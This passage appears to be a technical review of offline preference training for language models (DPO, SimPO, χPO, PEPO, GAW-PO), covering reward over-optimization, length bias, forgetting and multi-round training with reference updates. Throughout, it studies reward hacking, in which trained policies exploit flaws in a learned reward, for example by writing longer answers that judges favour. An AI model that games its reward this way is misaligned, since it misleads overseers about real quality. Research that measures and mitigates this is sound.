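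The position of the peak should also depend on how much preference data there is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit for a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. The best of N such responses lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't help a policy find anything better than the best of 2M. A policy with a KL budget of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), which gives an overall limit of

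σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2M) } ).

This assumes that every stored response would suit every prompt, and the limit is lower otherwise. For 92,000 comparisons, KL beyond about 12 nats can't raise the limit, and ten times as much data increases that threshold by only 2.3 nats. Song and colleagues' DPO models, also trained on Reddit summaries, had moved 45 to 69 nats from their starting distribution.

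That comparison is a rough guide, because the model assumes that all of the policy's KL divergence comes from choosing better responses, while real training also changes the policy in ways that don't affect the reward. In experiments with separate reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted growth with the square root of ln M fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. Nobody has yet shown that offline preference training follows the same law.

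### Results on larger models

Larger models also over-optimize, though sometimes later. Barla and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. With DPO, each model's win rate against its starting model rose over the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was not the best, so early stopping on that loss would not have solved the problem.

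This decline came several epochs later than in the Pythia runs. Model size may be part of the reason, but Barla and colleagues also used a broader dataset and trained only low-rank adapters. In Pipano and colleagues' DPO runs, an 8-billion-parameter model had declined by its second epoch. Those runs are a closer comparison to the Pythia runs because both used Reddit summaries.

### Length as an easy target

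The best-documented flaw that preference-trained policies exploit is a bias toward length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 versus 75.7 tokens in the dialogues and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β led to longer answers.

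In a run on the dialogues with β = 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate peaked at the same point, and further training, to the end of the two epochs, increased only length and KL. GPT-4, which judged the answers, tends to favour long ones, so even the peak win rate may overstate the real improvement.

Park and colleagues then looked for the length bias in the implicit reward. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the stored responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. A developer who checked only the stored pairs would have missed the bias.

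As a remedy, they subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward in the classical objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. The resulting loss is

−log σ( βm + α · (n_w − n_l) ),

where m is the margin and n_w and n_l are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. With α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and a pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. Training then learns less from pairs in which length could explain the choice. SimPO's per-token average addresses length in a different way.

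In the two-epoch dialogue experiment, the length penalty kept answers from growing much, and the win rate rose steadily throughout. The final model beat plain DPO, with less than 40% of plain DPO's KL and answers just over half as long. Park and colleagues also compared models that wrote equally long answers. Those trained with the penalty and a small β had higher KL and clearly better win rates than those trained without it at β = 0.5. Length and KL are therefore only loosely connected, and extra drift can improve answers without making them longer.

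However, Rafailov and colleagues found that the same length penalty didn't remove over-optimization. They trained Pythia 2.8B on summaries at a range of β values, and the win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased. At low KL, the models with the penalty did worse than those without it, and the penalty may have made over-optimization more severe. Park and colleagues saw steady improvement at one value of β, on a different dataset. When a penalty stops outputs from getting longer, over-optimization apparently occurs through other flaws in the reward if the policy has enough freedom.

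A tight limit on drift doesn't prevent length from growing either. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much answer length explains the variation in log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) across the policy's own answers. Length explained the most for the 1B model, and at every model size it explained more when the KL limit was tight. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or little room to drift relies on the simplest feature that predicts preferences. If so, the first few nats of drift may make answers longer, and a low KL doesn't show that the policy has learned anything more valuable.

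### Online and offline training at equal drift

The quality gained from a given amount of drift can also depend on where the training responses come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training with the same IPO loss. The offline policies learned from stored pairs. The online policies generated new pairs throughout training, and a preference model trained on the stored pairs labeled the preferred response in each. Online training therefore used no additional information about what people prefer.

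A larger preference model with 11 billion parameters supplied the "true" preferences in this experiment. It labelled all the stored pairs and later judged the trained policies, most of which had 770 million parameters. The team used four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

As KL increased, quality rose and then fell for both online and offline training. At equal KL, the online policies were generally better, and they reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues had tuned only the offline runs extensively, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the offline policies' lower scores. They then tested five possible explanations.

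| Possible reason for the offline disadvantage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses are less varied | Offline training on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on general chat |
| Stored responses are of lower quality | Offline training on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies rank responses less accurately | Comparison of ranking accuracy with win rate | No clear relationship |
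| The loss pushes rejected responses down | Imitation of the better response in each pair | Disadvantage remained, except on general chat |
| The policies are too small | Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Disadvantage shrank, but slowly |

The most informative experiment shuffled the pairs from the online run, which would reproduce that run exactly if kept in their original order. Putting them in random order removed most of their benefit, although a little shuffling did no harm. The policy seems to learn most from comparisons between responses it is currently likely to write.

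Further tests with different pools support this reading. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked much better than pairs from two later policies, even though the later policies wrote better answers. The squeezing effect could be part of the reason, since responses from a policy that has changed a lot may be unlikely under the starting model.

Ranking accuracy again predicted answer quality poorly. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of stored pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked them no better than chance but wrote better answers.

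These results can be reconciled with the RRHF experiments, in which fresh responses caused a collapse and a fixed pool prevented it. Fresh responses can improve quality more per nat of drift and still let the policy exploit the reward model over a long run. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare their models at equal KL, and they measured success with the same reward model that had guided training. Tang and colleagues' online runs also over-optimized eventually, and their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the stored data. A fixed pool may limit how far some models move, but it doesn't make that movement safer.

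### A stronger penalty on large increases

Several methods are meant to prevent reward hacking by limiting how much the policy favors responses whose reward is uncertain. Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak for this. If t = π(y) / π_ref(y) is the factor by which a response's probability has changed, the KL penalty averages log t over the policy's responses, while their χ² (chi-squared) penalty averages t, apart from constants. A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely therefore contributes 6.9 to the KL average and 1,000 to the χ² average, in both cases weighted by its probability under the policy.

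The ratio t matters because it determines how far errors in the reward can spread. Suppose the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε² on responses from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the policy's own responses is at most

√( E[t] · ε² ),

where E averages over the policy's responses. In an earlier example, a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 had a reward that was too high by 10, which gave a mean squared error of only 0.01. For a policy that always writes this response, E[t] is 10,000 and the limit is √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, exactly the error that the policy exploits. The KL divergence of that policy is only 9.2 nats.

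χPO turns this penalty into a loss by replacing log t in DPO with t + log t:

−log σ( β · [ t_w + log t_w − t_l − log t_l ] ).

Huang and colleagues also clip the term inside σ to a fixed range. They keep the logarithm, which corresponds to a KL penalty, because a pure χ² penalty can give some responses zero probability, which breaks the derivation. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ideal χPO policy makes no response more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as before, whereas the KL penalty alone allows a factor of up to about exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 11 and 22,000.

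The example where DPO with a supervised term failed shows both the benefit and the drawback. It had a safe response with a reward of 0.5 and two rare responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, that couldn't be distinguished using the data. At β = 0.05, the ideal policies are as follows.

| Penalty | Safe response | Rare response that training picks | True reward if the pick is wrong | True reward if the pick is right |
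|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 4% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| χ² and KL | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If both picks are equally likely, the two penalties give the same average reward of 0.50. The χ² penalty removes the risk but also prevents the policy from benefiting when the uncertain estimate is correct.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the stored data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. They tested it on summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia 1B, using three random seeds and GPT-4o as judge. The table gives win rates.

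| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO also had much lower KL at the same β. Its main advantage is tolerance of long training and a small β. At their best settings, the two methods differ by 0.7 points, which is less than the standard error, and χPO still declined after four epochs at β = 0.05.

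The same β constrains the model more strongly in χPO than in DPO. When log t rises by a small amount, t + log t rises by (1 + t) times that amount, so at the start of training, where t = 1, χPO behaves like DPO with twice the β. The difference grows as preferred responses become more likely. At β = 0.005, making a preferred response 148 times as likely (a gain of 5 nats) adds about 0.77 to the scaled margin in χPO but only 0.025 in DPO, so χPO stops pushing its probability up much sooner.

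When a preferred response loses probability, t is close to zero and χPO behaves almost like DPO, so it offers little direct protection against displacement. But its win rate fell far less than DPO's in Pipano and colleagues' runs with Llama 3 8B, so its stability seems to extend to larger models.

### Caution without knowing who wrote the data

χPO measures uncertainty by how rarely the reference model writes a response, which makes sense only if the reference model also produced the stored data. Barla and colleagues built an example with three responses in which it did not. The best response made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the reference model. χPO treated its high reward as unreliable and favoured a worse response that the reference model wrote almost all the time, although the data contained little evidence about that one.

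PEPO instead estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among its DPO-style adapters, each trained on a separate part of the data. After a correction that puts the adapters' implicit rewards on a common scale, it takes the lowest probability any adapter gives each response, then rescales these values to sum to one.

Suppose two models have learned from different halves of the data, and the correction is the same for both:

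| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Lower value | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| PEPO | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Model 1 has moved 40% of its probability to the unseen response, but PEPO produces that response only 8% of the time. To sample from this distribution, PEPO can draw a response from one model and accept it with a probability equal to the lower of the models' probabilities for that response, divided by the sampled model's own. Here it would accept 65% of draws. The more the models' probabilities differ, the more draws this takes, so for their large experiments Barla and colleagues combined the models at each token, which is faster but only approximate.

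PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models where DPO's declined. Two adapters were enough for Mistral and Zephyr, and three for Llama. Adding more made results worse for Mistral and Zephyr, because each adapter had fewer pairs to learn from. For 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000, the theory's formula requires an ensemble of more than 7,000, so the guarantee doesn't explain why two or three work. PEPO also has to run every adapter when it generates text, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights for further training.

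Disagreement between models exposes errors that arise by chance in one part of the data, but not a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. If preferred responses tend to be longer in every part, all the models may learn to favour long answers, and taking the lowest probability won't correct the bias they share. χPO has a similar weakness, because it limits large increases in probability but doesn't correct a consistent preference for length among responses that the reference model often produces. These methods therefore complement a length penalty, which works only against a flaw the developer already knows about.

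## When does preference training damage other abilities?

Preference training can damage other abilities even while it improves the behaviour it targets. A model's chat answers may get better while it becomes less accurate in mathematics, breaks a required output format or recalls fewer facts. Researchers call such losses forgetting, or an alignment tax when preference training causes them. They differ from over-optimization, which makes the model worse at the targeted behaviour itself. Win rates and held-out preference pairs can miss losses in other abilities because their prompts closely resemble those in the training data.

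### Mathematics after chat training

Meng and colleagues tested their chat models on six standard benchmarks and AlpacaEval 2. On Mistral-7B Base, SimPO more than doubled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, while accuracy on GSM8K's word problems fell from 28.1% to 22.2%. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in all four setups.

| Training | Supervised term | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct | Average change (points) |
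|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.1% | 40.5% | 46.3% | 68.7% | – |
| DPO | no | 21.8% | 40.3% | 38.7% | 49.8% | −8.3 |
| IPO | no | 27.1% | 39.4% | 22.7% | 58.2% | −9.0 |
| SimPO | no | 22.2% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% | −11.0 |
| CPO | yes | 33.1% | 38.7% | 46.9% | 67.4% | +0.6 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 33.7% | 39.7% | 48.8% | 66.6% | +1.3 |
| ORPO | yes | 42.2% | 36.9% | 50.0% | 64.6% | +2.5 |
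| RRHF | yes | 4.8% | 37.8% | 44.3% | 66.1% | −7.7 |

DPO lost nearly as much accuracy as SimPO despite its reference model, and IPO's finite target margin did not protect its accuracy. Three of the four methods with a supervised term in their loss function kept their accuracy on average. The fourth, RRHF, did not because it collapsed on Mistral Base. KTO, which scores each response separately, has no supervised term and lost only 2.6 points on average, so the term can't fully explain why some methods kept more of their accuracy than others.

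Other abilities improved or barely changed. Models trained with DPO and SimPO scored within 2 points of the starting model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in every setup. DPO lowered Llama 3 Instruct's average over the six benchmarks by only 1 point, even though it lowered the GSM8K score by 19.

Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the drop in arithmetic scores, including the choice of preference data, the training settings and a mismatch between the chat templates used in training and testing. If the template mismatch is a cause, some of the lost points are due to the format of the test prompts and not to a loss of arithmetic ability.

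Training with DPO, IPO or SimPO often lowers accuracy in mathematics, but not always. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 7B for one epoch on about 209,000 preference pairs. Accuracy on MATH was 67.7% before training, 68.7% after DPO, 68.1% after IPO and 68.6% after SimPO. The average over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering rose by about 1 point with each loss. The pairs included calculations and structured extraction tasks, which may have helped, but the model and training settings also differed from those of Meng and colleagues.

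### One task collapses while another holds

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, by Ye Yuan, tests more carefully for damage outside the trained behaviour. A study that finds no significant drop in an ability may have been too small to detect one. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which counts an ability as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for its change lies entirely within a set margin, here 5 points either way. Yuan fixed the margin, the scoring rules and the analysis before running six of the eight random seeds.

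The model, Qwen3.5-4B, had already received supervised training on questions about company filings. Yuan then trained low-rank adapters amounting to 0.034% of its parameters. The loss was DPO with log-ratios averaged per token and β = 0.5, plus a supervised term weighted at 0.5. Training took 180 updates of 8 pairs, or 2.6 passes over 549 pairs. In about 70% of the pairs, the preferred response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers and dates. In the rest, the rejected response was a tool call with the wrong tool name.

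Yuan tested three tasks with 160 items each. In the extraction task, the model extracts a company's ticker symbol, a section and a date from a passage. In the tool-call task, it writes a function call in JSON, a structured text format. In the routing task, it classifies the user's question with one of five labels.

| Task | Before | After | Change (points) | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
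| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | yes |
| JSON tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 | not shown |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 | no |

The tool-call result narrowly missed the criterion, with one of its two intervals reaching −5.3. Of the 45 new tool-call errors, 35 were wrong tickers. Routing lost the most accuracy with every seed, but its final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77%.

Routing failed in two ways, which developed differently during training. The scaled margin in this table is β times the per-token margin, so a scaled margin of 3 corresponds to 6 nats per token.

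| Scaled margin | Routing accuracy | Invented label | Valid but wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 1.1 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.1 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.1 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.7 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

By the first row, after 20 updates, accuracy had already dropped by nearly 9 points. Yuan used a constant learning rate with no warm-up, which may account for some of this early drop. Later the model began to invent labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. These invented labels then became less common, but the model chose valid but incorrect labels more and more often.

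The supervised term seems to have prevented displacement on the stored pairs. Preferred responses ended up about as likely as at the start, and the falling probability of rejected responses accounted for at least 96% of the margin. Routing still collapsed, so preventing displacement on those pairs was not enough to protect it. Yuan did no run without the term, so we can't tell whether the term limited the damage or added to it through its own gradient, which came mostly from long prose answers.

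Yuan suggests that routing suffered because a bare label is so unlike those long answers. Three tasks are too few to test this. Like routing, extraction had no preference pairs of its own, but many of its items shared a company and section with the training data, and this overlap may have protected it.

### What a low KL and a strict scorer can hide

At the end of training, mean KL from the starting model was only 0.08 nats per token on the correct extraction answers. A developer who monitored only that number would have missed the collapse in routing. The log-probability of correct answers fell by 0.15 nats per token on extraction, 1.04 on tool calls and 1.47 on routing, so the policy had changed far more on those last two tasks. The KL was also measured on stored answers rather than on the trained model's own outputs.

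The KL figure is even harder to interpret because Yuan trained and tested the model with weights compressed to 4 bits but measured KL on the uncompressed model with the same adapters. At the end of training, the average scaled margin was 7.1 in the compressed model and 3.0 in the uncompressed one. The compressed model, which lost 30 points, may therefore have drifted further than the measured KL suggests.

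Even when KL is measured on the right task, a low average can hide a large loss of accuracy, because most tokens in a structured answer are predictable from the format. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and only one involves a real decision. If the model's probability of the right choice falls from 95% to 5%, the KL at that token is 2.65 nats. With the other 29 tokens unchanged, the average is 0.09 nats per token, about the same as Yuan measured on extraction, yet the model now nearly always gives the wrong answer. Extraction accuracy held up in these runs, but the low KL alone couldn't have shown that.

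Scoring can also create the opposite error, making an ability look damaged when it is mostly intact. At a scaled margin of about 3, extraction accuracy appeared to drop to 62% under exact matching. In nearly all the failed items, the model wrote "1" where the reference answer was "Item 1", and accuracy was 99% once the scorer treated the two as equal. Yuan found this in a pilot run and fixed the scoring rule before the main experiment. Whether the distinction matters depends on the use. A program that expects "Item 1" may fail on "1", even though the model has read the passage correctly.

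### Correct content in rejected responses

Rejected answers are usually partly correct. A failed solution to a maths problem, for example, may contain several correct steps, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole text. Dutulescu and colleagues designed GAW-PO to preserve the useful parts by giving each token of the rejected response its own weight.

To set the weights, they compute the gradient that would make a rejected token more likely. They take its inner product with the gradient that makes the preferred response more likely, and also with the average of such gradients over the dataset. Call the larger of the two products s. A high s means that pushing this token down would also undo some of what the model should learn. The token's log-ratio in the DPO loss then gets the weight

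σ( −s / max|s| ),

where the maximum is over the tokens of that response. Every weight therefore lies between 0.27 and 0.73, with useful tokens at the low end. Computing them costs about one and a half times as much as a training run, but the weights can serve for any number of runs.

The team trained Olmo 3 7B with DPO and GAW-PO at seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002, using the same learning rate for both methods. DPO's average benchmark score peaked at around 0.02 and fell sharply below that. At 0.002, DPO had lost almost all of its ability in every category. GAW-PO stayed stable across all seven values and scored best at the smallest. To find out why, the team ran two controls at β = 0.002, one that gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 and one that used random weights.

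| Training at β = 0.002 | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | HumanEval+ (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.9% | 67.7% | 68.8% |
| GAW-PO weights | 47.8% | 76.6% | 75.4% |
| Uniform weight | 45.7% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
| Random weights | 44.5% | 76.6% | 53.9% |

Roughly halving the push on rejected responses was enough to prevent the general collapse, regardless of which tokens were spared. The limit on spillover from rejected to preferred responses, described in the section on the supervised loss, may explain why. A uniform weight of 0.489 on rejected tokens raises that limit from 1 to about 2 at every margin, whereas the supervised term in that section's example barely raised it at the start of training.

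The choice of tokens still mattered for code. All three versions improved equally in mathematics, but the two controls fell below the starting model on HumanEval+. It isn't clear that gradient alignment reliably prevents such a drop. Replacing the dataset's average gradient with the averages of two clusters lowered the HumanEval+ score to 63.0%, but with four clusters it returned to 75.6%.

These results weaken the case for judging harm by how far a model moves from its starting point. A smaller β normally allows more drift, so the best GAW-PO model had probably moved a long way while improving on nearly every benchmark. But Dutulescu and colleagues didn't measure KL, and GAW-PO's weaker push on rejected tokens may reduce how far the policy moves at a given β. Comparing DPO and GAW-PO at equal KL would show how much the direction of movement matters.

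Factual recall raises a similar problem. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, trained a model on text containing new facts, then used preference training to help it recall them. The preferred response was a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own answer to the same question. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was correct and differed from the reference only in length or wording. DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, including these correct ones, and it failed to improve accuracy.

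The remedy uses a judge model to find pairs in which both answers are correct, then reverses the preference in those pairs. If p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). With 100 pairs that differ factually and 200 in which both answers are correct, that weight is 0.5, so the pressure towards the reference answers' style cancels out at the start of training. An extra penalty keeps the correct rejected answers from becoming less likely. These changes improved accuracy while preserving general abilities. Ordinary DPO did not produce this gain. No loss of knowledge was measured, but the result shows how a preference dataset can penalize facts the model already knows.

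### How well KL predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the strongest case for using distance from the starting distribution as a measure of harm. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, varying the settings and using either imitation of correct answers or online reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less performance on those benchmarks.

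The best predictor of forgetting was forward KL from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. In the image experiment, reverse KL explained 93%, while the size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%.

In that smaller experiment, the network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture, so many different behaviours were correct. Training the network to imitate arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead chose the correct labels that kept the network closest to its starting distribution, imitation caused the least forgetting of all. In this experiment, forgetting depended more on which outputs the network learned than on the training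 algorithm.

They also prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model among those that always answer correctly. If the policy can represent any distribution, this is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. If the starting model solves a problem 25% of the time, the reverse KL on that problem is only ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

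*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. It compared imitation with online reinforcement learning on instruction following, MMLU and Countdown, a task in which the model writes an equation that reaches a target number. Across two small models, three methods and three tasks, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52. Llama 3.2 1B had a KL of 71 after reinforcement learning on Countdown but no loss on other tasks, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a KL of 3 after imitation on MMLU and an average loss of 14 points. KL may therefore be useful for comparing runs on one task, but a KL limit that prevents forgetting on one task may not prevent it on another.

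### Whether the model's own samples prevent forgetting

Reinforcement learning trains on samples from the current model, which might explain why it causes less forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this by varying the source of the correct answers that a model imitated. The table gives the average number of points lost on tasks outside the training data.

| Model and training task | Answers from Llama 3.3 70B | Answers from the starting model | Online reinforcement learning |
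|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Training on answers from the starting model caused less forgetting in three of the six cases and more in the other three, so a fixed pool of the model's own samples did not reliably prevent forgetting. Imitation with new samples generated at the start of each epoch reached similar accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made almost no difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. These results suggest that fresh samples are the main protection against forgetting.

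The learning rate may have added to the damage from imitation. The two models in the table were trained at 10⁻⁴, at least 100 times the usual rate for DPO or SimPO. A lower rate of 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the model learned the new task less well, even with more epochs.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to offline preference losses, which Chen and colleagues didn't test. Shenfeld and colleagues included SimPO in one experiment on science questions, where it caused about as much forgetting as imitation did. But other models wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers, and the learning rates were 10⁻⁵ or higher, at least ten times those Meng and colleagues chose. The loss Shenfeld and colleagues give also leaves out SimPO's per-token average. The result shows that comparing good and bad answers doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, but it probably overstates how much forgetting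 a normal SimPO run causes.

Meng and colleagues' GSM8K results offer some indirect evidence. The stored responses came from the starting models in their two Instruct setups and from other models in their two Base setups. With DPO, accuracy fell by 0.2 and 18.9 points in the Instruct setups and by 6.4 and 7.7 points in the Base setups. The largest loss was in Llama 3 Instruct, which was trained on its own responses, but it was also the best at mathematics before training, so its accuracy had the furthest to fall. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, models trained on their own responses began to refuse less, which also does not suggest that a fixed pool of own-model pairs is safe. None of these studies isolated the effect of the data by training the same starting model with the same preference loss on its own pairs and on another model's.

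## What changes when training is repeated in rounds?

In Chen and colleagues' imitation runs, the model forgot little when it wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch. Preference training that runs in rounds can also use fresh responses without becoming fully online. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to every prompt, a reward model or an automatic check ranks them, and an offline loss trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The new policy then writes the responses for the next round.

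In mathematics training with rounds of typical size, Xiong and colleagues split 60,000 prompts into three sets, one for each round. With 30 solutions per prompt, each round yielded 15,000 to 20,000 pairs, and they trained on these for at most one epoch.

Each round restores some of the restraints described in earlier sections. The run is short, and its learning rate warms up and decays again. The response pool also stays close to the policy that trains on it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this for Mistral 7B Instruct in *AIPO*. The model's own responses had an average log-probability of −0.27 per token, compared with −1.14 for preferred responses in UltraFeedback and −1.93 for rejected ones. By Ren and Sutherland's account, training on likelier responses should reduce squeezing.

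After the first round, the training responses come from the updated policy instead of the starting model. Suppose each round trains the policy to imitate the best of four of its own samples, always with the same reward. After two rounds the policy matches the best of 16 samples from the starting model, and after three rounds the best of 64. Each round moves the policy at most 0.64 nats from where that round began, but the bound on the total distance after three rounds is 3.17 nats. Losses that also lower the probability of rejected responses have no such bound, even in one round. When RRHF resampled every 32 steps, its policy drifted so far that it collapsed into friendly nonsense.

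### Fixed and moving references

The effect of the KL penalty across rounds depends on which model is used as the reference. If the reference is always the starting model π₀, the ideal policy in every round is π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. Further rounds can supply better data about the reward r, but they don't move this ideal policy any further from π₀.

If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the exponents add up:

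π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp( r/β )

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp( r/β ) = π₀ · exp( 2r/β )

πₙ ∝ π₀ · exp( nr/β ) = π₀ · exp( r / (β/n) ).

Running n ideal rounds at strength β has the same effect as one round at β/n, so three rounds at 0.1 are equivalent to one at about 0.033. If β varies between rounds, the equivalent single round has a 1/β equal to the sum of the rounds' 1/β values. To match a single round at 0.1, three equal rounds would each need a β of 0.3.

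Errors in the reward accumulate in the same way. If the judge overrates some kind of answer by 0.1 and β is 0.1, one round multiplies the odds of that kind of answer over an equally good alternative by 2.7, and three rounds multiply them by 20. Replacing the judge each round helps only if the new judge makes different errors.

Real DPO runs stop short of these ideal solutions, but updating the reference between rounds still lets the model move further from its starting distribution. Each update resets every margin to zero, which returns each pair's weight to 0.5. In the one-parameter model from the section on small steps, a run with s = 100 and β = 0.1 ends at a margin of 46 nats. If all the rounds push in the same direction, three such runs reach a total of nearly 140 nats with a new reference each time, but only 57 with the original reference throughout.

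### An ablation in mathematics

Xiong and colleagues compared the two choices over three rounds, starting from their fully trained Gemma 7B. The third column of the table applies the β/n rule.

| Reference model | β in each round | Equivalent β for one ideal round | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Always the starting model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
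| Updated each round | 0.5 | 0.17 | 82.8% | 49.7% |
| Updated each round | 0.1 | 0.033 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Updated each round | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 81.7% | 50.1% |

Updating the reference added 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH at the same β. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gain to effectively removing the KL penalty, which lets training maximize the reward itself. They suspect this works in mathematics because checking a final answer is more accurate than scoring a chat response. They also note that some chat pipelines kept the starting model as the reference and still improved from round to round.

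A looser restraint can't fully explain why updating the reference helps. By the β/n rule, updating at β = 0.5 restrains the policy more than a fixed reference at 0.1, yet it gave higher accuracy on both benchmarks. The fixed-reference model also finished below the updated version's accuracy after one round (81.5% and 49.1%), although the two procedures are identical in that round. Unless chance explains this, the later rounds with a fixed reference lowered accuracy. One possible reason is that DPO can give too little weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, as described earlier, a problem that updating the reference removes.

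With β = 0.01, accuracy on GSM8K rose fastest in the first round but then gained less than with β = 0.1. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the policy generating less varied solutions for later rounds. A setting that performs best after one round may therefore be a poor choice for three rounds of training.

Xiong and colleagues took their training prompts from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, so both benchmarks measure accuracy in the training domain. They tested no other abilities, and the damage described in the previous section would not have appeared in these scores.

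### Reference resets in reinforcement learning

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether updating the reference has an effect that lowering β would not, though with online rather than offline training. In its experiments, small models learned to summarize Reddit posts through reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true preferences. It labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, which guided the policy, and it later judged the policy's summaries. In the runs with resets, the current policy became the new reference every 200 steps.

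They also ran DPO and Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), which updates DPO's reference model during training. The table gives win rates against the summaries in the dataset.

| Model | Before training | DPO | TR-DPO | Reinforcement learning, fixed reference | Reinforcement learning with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
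| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made almost no difference for the fourth.

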